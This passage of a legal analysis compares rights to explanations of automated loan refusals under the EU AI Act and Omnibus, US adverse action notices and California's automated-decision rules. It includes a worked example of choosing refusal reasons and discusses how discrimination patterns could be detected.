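The delay for high-risk systems covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 13. It does not cover Article 86, which is in a later chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, confirms that provisions the Omnibus did not delay apply from 2 August 2026, so on paper an applicant has been able to ask for an explanation since then.

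The applicant may have trouble getting an explanation. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the delay, and that the lender can tell her what a score was used for without a technical standard. Her argument fits the stated reasons for the delay better than the lender's does.

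The lender's second argument is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, so a private lender that installs its software before that date and leaves the design alone might never owe an explanation under Article 86. This could give lenders a reason to keep old software. Public authorities, by contrast, must comply by 2 August 2030.

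### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American credit law has required reasons for much longer. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a creditor that refuses someone credit has had to give the "principal reasons" in an *adverse action notice*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the necessary score. The lender normally has 30 days to send the reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them.

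A creditor does not have to disclose its model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the creditor need not even describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Giving "length of employment" as the reason can be enough, without stating the number of points or the threshold.

The official commentary gives two examples of how to choose the reasons, but does not prescribe a method. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. Suppose the applicants who only just passed average 3 years in their job, an income of €40,000 and 0.2 missed payments, which gives them 41 points.

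| Factor | Points below the average of all applicants | Points below the average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 12 | 4 |
| Income | 3 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 9 | 12 |

The main reason for the refusal is the applicant's short time in the job under the first method and the missed payment under the second. Both methods are acceptable, and she would not know which one the lender had used, or that the software would have recommended refusal even without the missed payment.

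She would therefore learn less from this notice than from the counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested. But she would receive the notice within weeks, without needing to know any data protection law, whereas CK spent years in court.

Congress intended the notices partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement* argues that, for this purpose, the stated reasons must faithfully reflect why the creditor made its decision. Otherwise a creditor could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and name a harmless factor instead, and the applicant could not tell from the notice.

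### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the technology before using it on them, and in many cases must let them opt out or appeal to a human.

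On request, a business must also explain the technology's logic so that the person can understand how it processed her information to produce an output about her. The business must tell her the outcome and how it used the output. These requirements combine an explanation of the output with disclosure of the system's role, much as two separate EU laws do together.

The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business decides without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a lender whose officers meet these conditions, even if the officers approve 98% of the recommendations. The business judges for itself whether its staff do so, as New York employers do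 with hiring tools.

The California rules also let a business leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas under the GDPR it would have to submit them to an authority or court. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants will have to rely on the federal notice. The state's rules will probably be more useful to job applicants rejected by software.

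### Correcting data, contesting decisions and finding discrimination

Suppose the missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to someone else. She most needs a copy of her data, which is disclosure. An explanation helps her find the entry that lowered her score, but the words "missed payment" in a letter do not identify the payment or who reported it. In the EU, she can get a copy of her data under Article 15 and have mistakes corrected. In the United States, a lender that used a credit agency's report must name the agency, and she can get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it.

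To contest a decision based on correct data, she needs an explanation of her own case and someone who must consider her objection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows Edwards and Veale in arguing that even an accurate account of which factors mattered is not meaningful if a person cannot use it to "contest, correct or object". The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, including those necessary for a contract. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to an explanation but not to a new decision, and an American lender that has sent an accurate notice does not have to reconsider. Edwards and Veale also warned that a right to explanation could make poor decisions acceptable as long as they came with some explanation.

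Neither her data nor her letter would help her show a pattern of discrimination. The lender might refuse reliable women more often than reliable men because more of the women have been in their current job for only a few years. It could still send every refused woman a truthful letter about her time in the job. Even a thousand such letters would not reveal the difference in refusal rates, because they contain nothing about the people who got loans.

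Someone therefore has to collect decisions about many people. The Digital Services Act comes closest to doing this in public. An online platform that removes a user's post must give the user a statement of its reasons and also send that statement to a database run by the European Commission. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls these statements the most developed existing records of individual decisions with prescribed content, but reports that platforms differ greatly in what they submit. The database also leaves out personal data, so a similar one for loan refusals might show how often lenders cite time in the job, but not how often they cite it to women.

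An authority needs the lender's records for that. Under the AI Act as amended, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which can demand them from the provider or deployer. Under strict conditions, the Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but it does not require them to look. A lender that has never compared its results for different groups may have no record of a pattern to hand over, so the authority would have to make the comparison itself.
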